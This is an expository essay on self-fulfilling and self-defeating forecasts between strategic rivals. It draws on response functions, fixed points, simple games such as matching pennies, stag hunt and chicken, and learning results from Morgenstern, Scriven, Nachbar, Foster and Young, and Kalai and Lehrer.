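# Forecasting between strategic rivals who forecast each other

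## What happens when a forecast reaches the people it is about

Governments, armies and firms try to forecast what their rivals will do, and the rivals forecast them in return. These forecasts differ from most others because the rival may learn of them, guess them, or notice actions based on them, and then change course. Economists and sociologists have worried about this problem since at least 1928, mostly in markets and elections, and game theorists study a closely related one. Machine-learning researchers took it up around 2020 because predicting people's behavior with a model often changes that behavior.

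A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but a forecast of an attack can change whether or when the attack happens. If a general staff puts the chance of an attack by a neighbor at 70%, it will probably respond, for example by calling up reserves. The neighbor will see this and may drop its plan, or attack before the reserves are in place. Either way, the 70% estimate is out of date, because it assumed that the neighbor faced an unprepared opponent.

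A *reflexive prediction* is a forecast that changes the chance of the event it predicts when someone makes it, acts on it or anticipates it. It is *self-fulfilling* if believing it or acting on it makes the event more likely, and *self-defeating* if doing so makes the event less likely. The forecast need not be public, because a rival who guesses it correctly can react as well as one who reads it.

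These definitions use chances because a forecast can matter a great deal without settling the outcome. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, objected that earlier philosophers had counted a prediction as reflexive only if announcing it was enough to make it come true or false. He imagined an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each flip a coin. Without an announcement, Smith's chance of winning is above 99.9%, since Jones needs all ten coins. If an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. Jones's chance is then above 99.9%, but the win is still not guaranteed, because Smith could get all ten coins.

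### The bank run and the Oedipus effect

The best-known example is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described an imaginary bank in 1932 that was solvent and had plenty of liquid assets. A rumor spread that it was insolvent. Depositors who believed the rumor lined up to withdraw their savings, the lines alarmed other depositors, and the bank failed. Merton's definition was narrower than the one above because it required the prophecy to be false at first and to become true through the behavior it provoked. His other examples included a student too anxious about an exam to study for it, and two nations that arm because they believe war between them is inevitable. In a footnote, he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy," but did not discuss it further.

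The philosopher Karl Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for any influence of a prediction on the event predicted, including cases where a forecast defeats itself. He named it after the Greek king who fulfilled an oracle's prophecy by trying to escape it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology, treats the term as a new name for Merton's idea, but Popper's description was broader.

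Merton thought that predictions could affect their own outcomes only in human affairs. He contrasted these with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not change when people predict its return. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed, and gave the counterexample of an automatic fire-control system, a machine that aims guns and obeys only natural laws. Grunberg (1986) took up this example in *Predictability and Reflexivity*. Grünbaum seems right, because a forecast becomes reflexive when something takes it as an input and acts on it, and a machine can do that as well as a bank depositor can.

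Reflexive forecasts also undermine the usual way of checking a forecaster, which is to see whether the forecast came true. Merton observed that a false prophet will cite what happened as proof of having been right all along. Kopec used probability to make the point. If announcing a bank's collapse is enough to cause it, the collapse will follow whether the economist's theory is sound or worthless, so it is no evidence for the theory. When the announcement influences the outcome without guaranteeing it, the outcome can be weaker or stronger evidence for the theory than it would otherwise be, or even evidence against it. Similarly, when an intelligence service forecasts hostility and then meets it, one cannot tell from the record alone whether the service read its rival well or provoked it.

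### The response function

The *response function* F makes it possible to work out when forecasts of this kind stop changing. F(p) is the true probability of an event when people act on a forecast of p. For tomorrow's rain, F is flat because the forecast doesn't affect the chance of rain. F rises with p where forecasts tend to fulfill themselves and falls where they tend to defeat themselves.

A forecast p is *self-consistent* if it stays true after everyone has reacted to it, so that F(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a *fixed point*. If F is continuous (has no sudden jumps), at least one fixed point must exist. The true chance cannot be below the forecast at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, so the curve must meet the line where the two are equal. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used a general version of this argument in 1954 to show that a correct public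 prediction can exist. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that in their model, a forecaster who wants to find that prediction has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the announcement. That is a lot to know even about a market, and a rival has reasons to hide how it would respond.

Even if a fixed point exists, repeated forecasts may move away from it. Suppose the event is an attack within the year. A forecaster issues a probability, both sides react to it, and the forecaster learns the new true probability and issues it as the next forecast.

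In the first example, F(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p. The rival attacks with a 10% chance if nobody expects it, and each ten-point rise in the forecast raises the true chance by five points. The self-consistent forecast is 0.2. A forecaster who starts at 0.6 and revises the forecast to match the true chance each round moves to 0.4, then 0.3, then 0.25, and so on toward 0.2, halving the error each time.

If the reaction is stronger, with F(p) = 1.5p − 0.15, then 0.3 is a self-consistent forecast, and a forecaster who says exactly 0.3 will stay right. A forecast of 0.35 makes the true chance of war 0.375, and revising the forecast to match raises the chance to 0.4125. Starting from 0.25, the same process lowers the chance to 0.225 and then 0.1875. Because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, F stops at those limits, which are therefore self-consistent too. The forecast that starts at 0.35 reaches certain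 war after seven revisions, while the one that starts at 0.25 reaches certain peace after five.

In the third case, F(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p, a higher forecast leads to better defenses against the attack, which lower its chance. The self-consistent forecast is 0.5. A forecast of 0.6 lowers the true chance to 0.38. If the forecast is then revised to 0.38, the defenders relax and the chance rises to 0.644, and the next revision lowers it to 0.327. The swings widen until the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 and is wrong every time.

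These cases differ in the slope of F, which measures how much the true chance moves for each point of change in the forecast. A self-consistent forecast is stable if the slope there lies between −1 and 1, meaning that forecasts return to it after a small error. *Lesson 4. Iteration and Fixed Points*, a set of university course notes, explains why. Close to the fixed point, each new error is roughly the old error multiplied by the slope. Errors shrink if the slope is 0.5, grow on the same side of the fixed point if it is 1.5, and grow while switching sides if it is −1.2. A slope of exactly 1 or −1 doesn't determine whether the forecast is stable.

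A response function can have both stable and unstable points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) updates Merton's story with a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a bank run. Its curve is F(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), which has self-consistent forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%. The slopes there are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64, so only the middle one is unstable. If the newspaper keeps updating its forecast, it ends up at 10% from any first forecast below 60%, and at 90% from any first forecast above 60%. Both final forecasts are honest, but a newspaper that settled at 90% would have helped cause the bank failures that made its forecast accurate.

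Machine-learning researchers call this subject *performative prediction*, a framework from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues' *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their term "performatively stable" can mislead, because it means that a prediction is self-consistent, not that small errors will die out. Two later results from this field limit what we can conclude from the slope rule.

The rule assumes that the forecaster moves all the way to the latest observed chance, but a more cautious one might move only halfway. In the third case above, moving halfway takes the forecast from 0.6 to 0.49 and then to 0.501, and the wild swings disappear. The main result of *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) is far more general. Any learning method whose average loss over a long run ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight converges on self-consistent predictions.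 But this result doesn't establish which self-consistent prediction the method will reach. In the second case, moving halfway from 0.35 gives 0.3625 and then 0.378, so caution slows the climb toward certain war but doesn't reverse it.

The other result concerns rivals whose response changes abruptly as the forecast changes. If a rival attacks whenever the forecast probability of attack is below 50% and never otherwise, no single forecast is self-consistent. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomize can still find forecasts that agree with outcomes across a wide range of statistical checks fixed in advance, however irregular the response. Against this rival, the forecaster would choose at random between forecasts just below and just above 50%, and attacks would come about half the time. Perdomo acknowledges that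 this may be worth little, because forecasts can pass every such check while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

### Three games

A forecaster who uses a response function assumes that the rival's reaction is fixed. When both sides forecast, each side's reaction depends on what it expects of the other, and game theory has terms for this situation. A player's *best reply* is the action that serves the player best, given what that player expects the other to do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others. It is the two-sided counterpart of a self-consistent forecast because, if both players expect the equilibrium and act on that expectation, both turn out to be right. A player with a *mixed strategy* chooses among actions at random with fixed odds, so a rival can predict only the odds.

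Whether predictability helps or hurts depends on the game. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the one who chooses the column.

In *matching pennies*, each player shows one side of a coin. Row wins if the coins match and Column wins if they differ.

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
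| **Row: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

An army choosing which of two passes to attack through is in Column's position, as is Sherlock Holmes when he picks a railway station at which to escape Professor Moriarty. The defender and Moriarty are in Row's. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because in every cell the loser would rather have chosen differently. If Column shows heads 60% of the time and Row knows it, Row shows heads every time and gains 0.2 a round on average. Row gains nothing from knowing the odds only when Column plays each side half the time. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the one equilibrium has both players randomizing evenly.

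A *stag hunt* is a game in which holding back is best if the other side holds back and dangerous if it does not. The name comes from a story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. For two states deciding whether to arm, the payoffs might look like this:

| | Column: hold back | Column: arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: hold back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row: arm** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

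Both sides holding back is an equilibrium, and so is both sides arming. With these numbers, holding back is the best reply as long as the chance that the other side arms is below one in three. If a state's rival puts the chance that the state will arm at 10%, the rival holds back, and the state benefits because it can safely do the same. If the rival's estimate is 40%, the rival arms, and then the state has to arm too, even if it never meant to. A forecast can therefore reassure or alarm, and either way it tends to fulfill itself. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each side arms a third of the time, but as with the 0.3 in the second response function, a small error in either direction leads away from it.

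*Chicken* is named after a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other. Each side wants the other to yield, and the worst outcome is that neither does.

| | Column: yield | Column: stand firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: yield** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row: stand firm** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here being predictable can help a player, provided the rival predicts firmness. If Column is sure that Row will stand firm, Column does best to yield, and Row gets 4. A reputation for yielding leaves Row with 1, because Column then stands firm. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one side always stands firm and the other always yields. In the third, each side stands firm half the time, and they collide in one encounter out of four.

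In the game of chicken, the effect of a forecast depends on who receives it. If Column is told that Row will stand firm, Column yields, which makes standing firm the right choice for Row, so the forecast fulfills itself. If each driver hears and believes that the other will stand firm, both yield, and the forecast defeats itself. Palacio-Vera draws the same contrast for large crowds. He calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and compares them to players in a stag hunt, which he calls the assurance game. He calls people who do the opposite of what they expect from others "hermits" and compares them to players of chicken. His example for trackers is a bank run, and his example for hermits is a traffic jam, since drivers who expect a road to be full stay off it.

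Real rivals seldom know which of these games they are in, and two sides may see the same crisis differently. That is one reason why people who have thought about rivals forecasting each other disagree so widely about whether mutual prediction reaches a stable outcome, or whether each new forecast gives the other side a reason to act differently. They also disagree about whether a stable outcome would be peaceful, since two states in a stag hunt can both end up fully armed, each having predicted the other correctly.

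## The view that rivals who predict each other can reach no stable forecast

In a 1928 book on business forecasting, the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that forecasts of human behavior defeat themselves, most clearly when two clever people try to forecast each other. According to Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), a history of the first American economic forecasters, Morgenstern wrote the book during a stay at Harvard and used it to attack the forecasts of the Harvard Economic Service. He thought the economy was too complex to follow the regular patterns in the service's curves. He also argued that even in a regular economy, any widely accepted forecast "sets up reactions which doom it to failure."

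### Holmes and Moriarty

Morgenstern illustrated the point with Arthur Conan Doyle's story in which Sherlock Holmes flees Professor Moriarty, and returned to it in a 1935 essay on perfect foresight and economic equilibrium. Holmes sees Moriarty at the station as he leaves London on a train to Dover, where he can board a ship to the Continent. The train stops at Canterbury on the way. Moriarty can hire a faster train, and if both men get off at the same place, Holmes will probably die. Holmes expects Moriarty to race to Dover, so he gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go by.

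Morgenstern reasoned that a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen Holmes's move and stopped at Canterbury too. If Holmes had foreseen that, he would have stayed on the train to Dover, and a Moriarty who foresaw this would have gone to Dover as well. Each further step of "he thinks that I think" reverses the thinker's previous choice. Morgenstern concluded that only an arbitrary decision, not more knowledge, could end the chain. He thought the two men might deliberate so long that they never acted, or the less clever man might surrender in London because the chase had become pointless.

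The chain is endless because no ending would satisfy both men. If Moriarty foresees Holmes's choice perfectly, they get off at the same station, and if Holmes foresees Moriarty's, they get off at different ones. They can't both have perfect foresight, even if they think infinitely fast. Like the rival who attacks only when the forecast probability of attack is below 50%, Holmes does the opposite of what is forecast, so no forecast is self-consistent. In 1944 Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann solved the problem by letting both men choose at random.

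Morgenstern's example of Holmes and Moriarty suits military rivals better than the economy he had in mind. A firm that hears a forecast of recession may cut its spending or ignore the news, but it has no interest in proving the forecaster wrong. Holmes does, and so does a general planning a surprise attack.

### A person determined to prove the forecaster wrong

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven based a general argument on the desire to surprise a predictor. He described a "contrapredictive" person, who cares more about surprising the predictor than about any difference between the available options. He thought this motive was common in cards, business, love and war.

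Such a person can always choose at random, which leaves the predictor with one chance in five if there are five options. Scriven claimed that the person can do better. Suppose they know all the predictor's information and have time to work out what it implies before choosing. If it implies that they will take option A, they take option B instead, and the prediction is false. The only other possibility is that it implies no prediction. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help the predictor, because the other person can reconstruct it.

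Reversing the prediction doesn't help the predictor, because the other person can reconstruct the reversed prediction and defy that instead. An outside observer might do better, as long as the contrapredictive person isn't trying to defeat the observer too. Scriven noted that a person can falsify one fewer prediction than there are options, so if four forecasters each name a different one of an army's five possible routes, the army can prove them all wrong by taking the fifth.

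Scriven was less convincing about forecasts of odds. He wrote that if the predictor expects a certain kind of choice 70% of the time, the person can make it 30% of the time instead. This method fails at 50%, because the opposite frequency is also 50%. The person could still falsify that forecast by making the choice 80% of the time, but in matching pennies a rival who noticed would profit from the habit. Scriven himself expected play to settle in practice on a slightly biased random mixture, as it does with bluffing in poker.

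He also worked out what a rival gains from having more options. In his example, the Soviet Union can bomb either New York or Los Angeles, and American missile defenses have a 75% chance of handling the attack if they are all in the right city. Since the Americans have to guess which city that is, their chance is 37.5%. With five possible targets, it falls to 15%.

The argument doesn't apply if the contrapredictive person is wrong about what the predictor knows. Scriven replied that the person tends to discover such mistakes once the predictor acts on the forecast, and then corrects them or chooses at random. He therefore advised a predictor with secret information to save it until there was a great deal to gain from it.

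### Whether both sides can finish calculating

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found a gap in Scriven's proof. They called the two people the predictor and the avoider. The argument works only if the avoider has time to duplicate the predictor's calculation and the predictor has time to finish it. If the predictor runs out of time, the failure shows only that this particular predictor was too slow. Scriven had tacitly assumed that both could finish, and Lewis and Richardson named this assumption the Compatibility Premise.

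They saw no reason to accept that both sides can finish their calculations, because how much work each side must do depends on how much the other does. Suppose, as a simple case, that the predictor and the avoider each predict the other by going through all of the other's reasoning and then taking one more step. Each can then finish only by doing more calculation than the other, so they can't both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction succeeds, because the avoider doesn't learn which prediction to defy. If the predictor doesn't finish, the predictor has to guess.

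Scriven could have let the avoider take as long as it needed to calculate before choosing. Lewis and Richardson answered that the predictor could be given unlimited time too. Unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all, neither would ever finish, and Lewis and Richardson did not accept that anyone could calculate forever, even in principle. For any given predictor, there could be an avoider with enough computing power to escape it, but it doesn't follow that a single avoider could escape every possible predictor.

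I find their objection decisive against Scriven's claim of an unpredictability that no increase in knowledge or computing power could remove.

It weakens Morgenstern's point less, because two rivals with similar abilities may both be unable to finish predicting each other before a deadline, and then both have to guess.

In 2002, the economists Roger Koppl and Barkley Rosser restated the chase as a problem about computer programs and argued that Holmes's best reply is not computable. The game theorist Ken Binmore had raised the same kind of problem in 1987, and Nachbar summarized it in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996). Each player's reasoning is a procedure that receives a full description of the other player's procedure and returns a choice. An ideal procedure would always return the best reply to the other procedure's choice. No such procedure exists, because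 if both players of matching pennies had one, each choice would be a best reply to the other, and no pair of definite choices in that game meets that condition.

Letting Holmes's procedure toss coins doesn't help. Whatever odds it returns, Moriarty could have a procedure that computes them and goes to the likelier station, in which case Holmes's best reply would have been to go to the other station for certain. So no procedure finds the best reply to every opponent, but Holmes can still compute his best reply to a particular Moriarty, such as one who always goes to Dover.

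### Learning from a rival's past moves

Real rivals can't read each other's reasoning, but they can learn from watching each other for years. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that rational players will learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. Nachbar asked whether players could meet this condition just by treating a wide range of strategies as possible.

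Rivals who predict each other can't reach a stable forecast by allowing for every possible behavior, because no forecasting rule works against every opponent. Suppose a rule gives a probability each round that the rival will go left. A rival who goes left whenever that probability is 50% or less, and right whenever it is higher, makes the forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points every time. A forecaster therefore has to rule out some behavior, and the rival may behave in that way.

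Nachbar's example is a repeated game of matching pennies in which each player thinks the other will do one of three things: always show heads, always show tails, or toss a coin every round. A player with these beliefs does best by responding to the rival's opening move. From the second round on, Row, who wants to match, can show whatever Column showed first, and Column can show the opposite of what Row showed first. Neither strategy is among the three that the players thought possible.

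If both open with heads, Row keeps showing heads and Column switches to tails for good. Row has now seen a head and a tail, which rules out "always heads" and "always tails," so Row becomes certain that Column is tossing a coin. Every choice is equally good against a coin, so Row has no reason to change. Column wins every round from then on, and Row attributes the losses to bad luck.

Adding more strategies to the list doesn't solve the problem. Nachbar allowed the players to consider, for example, every strategy that depends on a limited number of past moves, or every strategy that a finite computer program could carry out. He required the list to be "neutral," which means roughly that it treats both players alike and includes trivial variations on its strategies. For any definite strategy Row picks from such a list, Column has a counter-strategy that wins every round by showing the opposite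 side of the coin. The counter-strategy is hardly more complicated, so it belongs on the list too. If Row can learn to recognize everything on Column's list, Row should notice this counter-strategy and respond to it. Row's original strategy keeps losing to it instead, so it can't be Row's best reply.

The best reply is therefore always more flexible than any strategy on the list. If the list grows, the best reply becomes more complicated too. A list of every possible strategy does contain the best reply, but nobody can learn to predict everything on it. In the published version, Nachbar (1997) states that each player will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played.

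The theorem covers repeated games in which neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the others, if the players care little enough about the future. In matching pennies and some other games, it holds however patient they are. Nachbar later generalized it in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003), but cautioned that players may still learn to predict each other, and that he had shown only that open-mindedness doesn't guarantee it. Norman replied in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) that players don't need to be able to learn every strategy on the list, only the optimal ones. Under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn to play an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games, in which both sides gain by matching their actions.

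### Matching pennies with uncertain payoffs

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a stronger conclusion for a narrower set of games. They placed no restrictions on what the players initially believe or how the players learn, but they assumed that neither player knows exactly how much the other values each outcome.

In one illustration, A and B play matching pennies for snacks instead of money. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes these snacks. After ten rounds, A notices that B has been alternating and expects tails next, so A plans to show tails. But if B is good at predicting A, B expects this and shows heads. A's forecast was reasonable, but it failed because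 B could tell that A was about to act on it.

Both players could avoid this by randomizing, but a perfectly rational player randomizes only when two actions have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose Row gains 1.02 instead of 1 from two heads, and the other payoffs in the usual game stay the same. Row is then indifferent only if the chance that Column shows heads is about 49.751%. Row will always show tails if it forecasts a 49.7% chance and always show heads if it forecasts 49.8%.

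Row's forecast will almost never be the exact number that makes Row indifferent between moves. The forecast depends on Row's initial beliefs and the moves so far, so after any given number of rounds there are only finitely many forecasts Row could hold. Because the payoffs come from a continuous range, the probability that one of those forecasts exactly balances them is zero. So players who think only about the current round always make definite choices, and at least one of them predicts badly in every round.

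Patient players are harder to analyze, because they might follow long, nonrandom patterns that the other side could learn. Foster and Young proved that patience still doesn't let both players predict well. If both did, neither could expect to win much, since one side's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. Each would then have to randomize for many rounds in a row, because the other could easily exploit a player who leaned heavily toward one action. The payoffs that would make a patient player indifferent for that long also have probability zero.

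The full theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Two players repeat a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and every equilibrium gives each action some chance of being played.
- Before play begins, small random amounts change the payoffs once and for all. Each player sees only their own payoffs, but both know the range and odds from which the changes came.
- Both players see every past move, base their forecasts only on those moves and what they knew at the start, and always choose what is best given those forecasts. They may care about the future as much or as little as one likes, as long as later payoffs count for less than earlier ones.

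If the random changes are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. Play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium either. A player learns to predict if the squared difference between the odds they forecast and the odds the rival actually uses, averaged over all rounds so far, shrinks to zero over time. This standard allows occasional bad forecasts, and it requires players to forecast only the rival's odds, not which action the rival ends up taking.

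Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, called this an uncertainty principle because "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned."

### How far the argument reaches

Foster and Young's result depends heavily on perfect rationality. In the example with the payoff of 1.02, if Column tosses a coin, Row's best reply is to show heads every time, which earns an average of 0.01 a round, compared with 0.005 for tossing a coin. If Row were willing to lose that 0.005 a round, Row could toss a coin too, and both players' forecasts of 50% would be exactly right. Nachbar's result depends less on perfect rationality. If the players' lists contain only definite strategies, it still holds when players accept choices slightly worse than the best, provided that they stay close to the best throughout the game.

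Rivals who fail to predict each other's individual moves can also produce a regular pattern overall. Foster and Young gave the example of "fictitious play," in which each player assumes that the rival will keep choosing each action as often as in the past, and picks the best reply. In matching pennies, each side ends up showing heads about half the time, and these long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium. Neither player is randomizing and neither can predict the other's next move, but an analyst who counted the moves might think that they had settled into equilibrium.

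The argument is strongest where one side wants the other to guess wrong, as with the place or timing of an attack. It is weaker where both sides gain from being understood, as in the stag hunt, where each side's reasoning about the other can stop with both holding back. Two rivals may be in both situations at once, as when they can form a stable forecast of whether there will be a war but not of where it would start.

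Unstable forecasts also need not lead to escalation. In matching pennies, the stakes stay the same however badly the players predict each other, and what one loses the other wins. Both can lose only in a different kind of game. Nachbar gave an example in which both players gain 1 if their coins match and lose 1 if they don't. Each again believes that the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss a coin. If Row opens with heads and Column with tails, each may then switch to the other's first choice and stay with it. Their coins never match, so both lose every round, each convinced that the other is choosing at random. Nachbar noted that real players would probably find a way to talk to each other and stop losing, but he left communication out because he wanted to know what repeated play could achieve alone.

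## The view that mutual prediction settles at an equilibrium

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern returned to the chase between Holmes and Moriarty. They asked with what probability each man should choose each station, rather than which one he should choose. Each man picks a station without knowing the other's choice, and Moriarty kills Holmes if they meet. The table gives each outcome's value to Moriarty, which Holmes tries to minimize.

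| | Holmes: Dover | Holmes: Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty: Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty: Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

A meeting at either station is worth 100 to Moriarty. If Holmes reaches Dover alone, he escapes to the Continent and Moriarty loses 50. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, Holmes is safe for the moment but still in England, and Moriarty scores 0.

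Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability x. If Holmes goes there too, Moriarty's expected payoff is 100x − 50(1 − x), or 150x − 50. If Holmes stops at Canterbury, it is 100(1 − x). The first figure is smaller when x is below 0.6, so Holmes should go to Dover in that case and stop at Canterbury when x is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6, both figures are 40, and knowing Moriarty's odds doesn't help Holmes. The same calculation for Holmes gives a probability of 0.4 for Dover and 0.6 for Canterbury, which holds Moriarty to an expected 40 whatever he does.

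According to Carter (1988) in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, Moriarty then catches Holmes 48% of the time, while Holmes reaches the Continent 16% of the time and escapes at Canterbury the other 36%.

Only Dover offers Holmes a complete escape, but he goes there less than half the time because Moriarty is more likely to look for him there. If Moriarty lost 200 instead of 50 when Holmes escaped to the Continent, Moriarty would go to Dover 75% of the time and Holmes only 25%. An analyst who looked only at what Holmes wanted would expect him to go to Dover more often.

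These odds end the chain of "he thinks that I think." If Moriarty works out Holmes's odds, he has no reason to change his own, and if Holmes realizes that Moriarty has done this, he has no reason to change his either. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a pair of strategies exists in every two-player game with finitely many options in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Morgenstern's book on forecasting came out the same year, but according to Sakai's *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games* (2021), Morgenstern learned of the proof only after he had written about Holmes a second time, in 1935.

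### Forecasting odds instead of acts

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in a footnote that Holmes was "as good as 48% dead" when his train left London. They found it somewhat misleading that Conan Doyle let Holmes win completely, since the odds favored Moriarty. Carter objected that this confuses the odds before the journey with its outcome. Holmes will either live or die, and the story's ending has a 36% chance.

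Carter is right, and his objection shows how little the equilibrium predicts. Each man will get off at one particular station, but the equilibrium gives only the odds for each station. A defender of the equilibrium can reply that a rival can't use anything more than the odds. If Moriarty could forecast Holmes's choice more confidently than the odds allow, Holmes's choices would have to follow some pattern, and Holmes would do better to remove it.

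Sakai objected instead that drawing lots makes sense in a game played many times but not in a single fight to the death. He couldn't imagine Moriarty preparing five lottery tickets, three for Dover and two for Canterbury, in the middle of a chase. But randomizing protects Holmes on a single trip too, because it works even if Moriarty has guessed how Holmes makes decisions.

Sakai's doubt is more convincing when Holmes thinks he understands Moriarty. As long as Moriarty keeps to his equilibrium odds, Holmes does equally well at either station, so his only reason to follow the 60–40 split is that Moriarty might discover and exploit any other choice. If Holmes is sure, as he was in the story, that Moriarty will race to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. The equilibrium describes two players who each expect the other to find and exploit any mistake.

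### Hayek on foresight

In his 1935 essay, Morgenstern concluded that unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium were irreconcilable. Hayek (1937), in *Economics and knowledge*, argued that correct foresight defines equilibrium, so people don't need to have it beforehand. A society is in equilibrium when each person's plan relies on exactly what the others intend to do. In his example, brickmakers and plumbers produce materials for a certain number of houses while buyers save up to pay for them. If they are all preparing for the same number, they can all carry out their plans. If not, somebody will have to change theirs.

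Under this definition, the puzzle of how two men with perfect foresight could decide becomes the question of whether any two of their plans are compatible. No pair is compatible if Holmes and Moriarty must each choose a definite station, but one pair is if each can choose his station at random with set probabilities.

Hayek admitted that the definition doesn't explain how anyone would reach such plans. He treated the claim that people tend toward equilibrium as an empirical one about how they learn, and thought economists were "pretty much in the dark" about when and how it happens. Since everyone revises their decisions as they learn about everyone else's, he saw no reason the revisions should ever end. He added that foresight has to be correct only about what people will discover as they carry out their plans. An equilibrium may last only because some people never learn a fact that would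 change their minds.

### Proofs that a self-consistent forecast exists

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani considered a published price forecast that leads buyers and sellers to change what they do. They argued that if a correct private forecast is possible, a correct public one is too. Simon considered an election poll in a paper the same year. Some voters may join the predicted winner, and others may rally to the predicted loser, but if the vote changes smoothly with the published figure, at least one figure will come true after voters have read it.

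With a single forecast, the proof is the one already given for the response function. Forecasts of several events at once require Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. A pair of forecasts, giving the chance that each of two rivals will arm, can be drawn as a point in a square, with one chance on each axis. When the rivals react to these forecasts, their true chances of arming form another point in the same square. If the second point depends continuously on the first, then by Brouwer's theorem there is at least one self-consistent pair of forecasts, for which the two points are the same. The theorem also holds for a cube and its equivalents in higher dimensions, so it covers any finite number of forecasts.

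Continuity is easier to accept for millions of voters than for one rival, who may switch abruptly from waiting to attacking. But if the rival's switching point varies unpredictably, for example with who attends a cabinet meeting, the chance of attack will change gradually with the forecast. A rival can also randomize at the exact forecast where attacking and waiting are equally good, so any probability of attack is possible there. Allowing players to randomize let John Nash use theorems of the same kind in 1950 and 1951 to prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, which may require randomizing.

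Brouwer's theorem doesn't show how many such points there are. The newspaper forecasting a bank run had three self-consistent forecasts to choose from. The theorem also doesn't show whether forecasts return to one of these points after an error. With two rivals, that depends on both of them.

Suppose state A arms with probability 1.5b − 0.1, where b is A's forecast of the probability that B arms, and B arms with probability 0.5a + 0.1, where a is B's forecast for A. If both forecasts are 20%, both are right. If A mistakenly forecasts 30% for B, A's own probability of arming rises to 35%. When B forecasts that 35%, its probability becomes 27.5%, and when A forecasts that in turn, A's falls to 31.25%. Each full exchange multiplies the error by 0.75, the product of the two slopes, so both probabilities return to 20%.

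Now suppose B reacts more strongly, so that its chance of arming is 0.8a + 0.04. Forecasts of 20% are still self-consistent, but the product of the slopes is now 1.2. After the same mistake, B's chance of arming rises to 32%, then 34.4%, and keeps rising until it reaches 84% and A is certain to arm. A follows the same rule in both cases, but its overreaction to B is harmless only when B reacts mildly.

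### Learning with a grain of truth

In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer gave one answer to Hayek's question about how people come to foresee each other correctly. They studied players who repeat a game indefinitely. Each player starts with a list of strategies the rival might be using and assigns a probability to each. After every round, the player raises the probability of strategies that fit the rival's move well and lowers the others. Kalai and Lehrer's "grain of truth" condition, in its simplest form, is that each player gives the rival's actual strategy some chance from the start.

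If this condition holds, the player's forecasts of the whole future of the game approach the truth. This is so even if the rival is also learning and changing its behavior, because its way of learning is part of its strategy. Both players then choose best replies to nearly correct forecasts, so their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in the sense that neither could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies.

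*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrated the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any one round, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player thinks that the other will cooperate until some particular round, which may never come, or until someone defects, and will then defect forever.

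The best reply to any such beliefs is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's list includes the strategy the other actually uses. The players end up either cooperating forever or, after some point, defecting forever. Expecting defection can cause it. A player who is fairly sure that the other will defect in round 50 may do best to defect in round 49, and a rival who expects that has a reason to defect in round 48.

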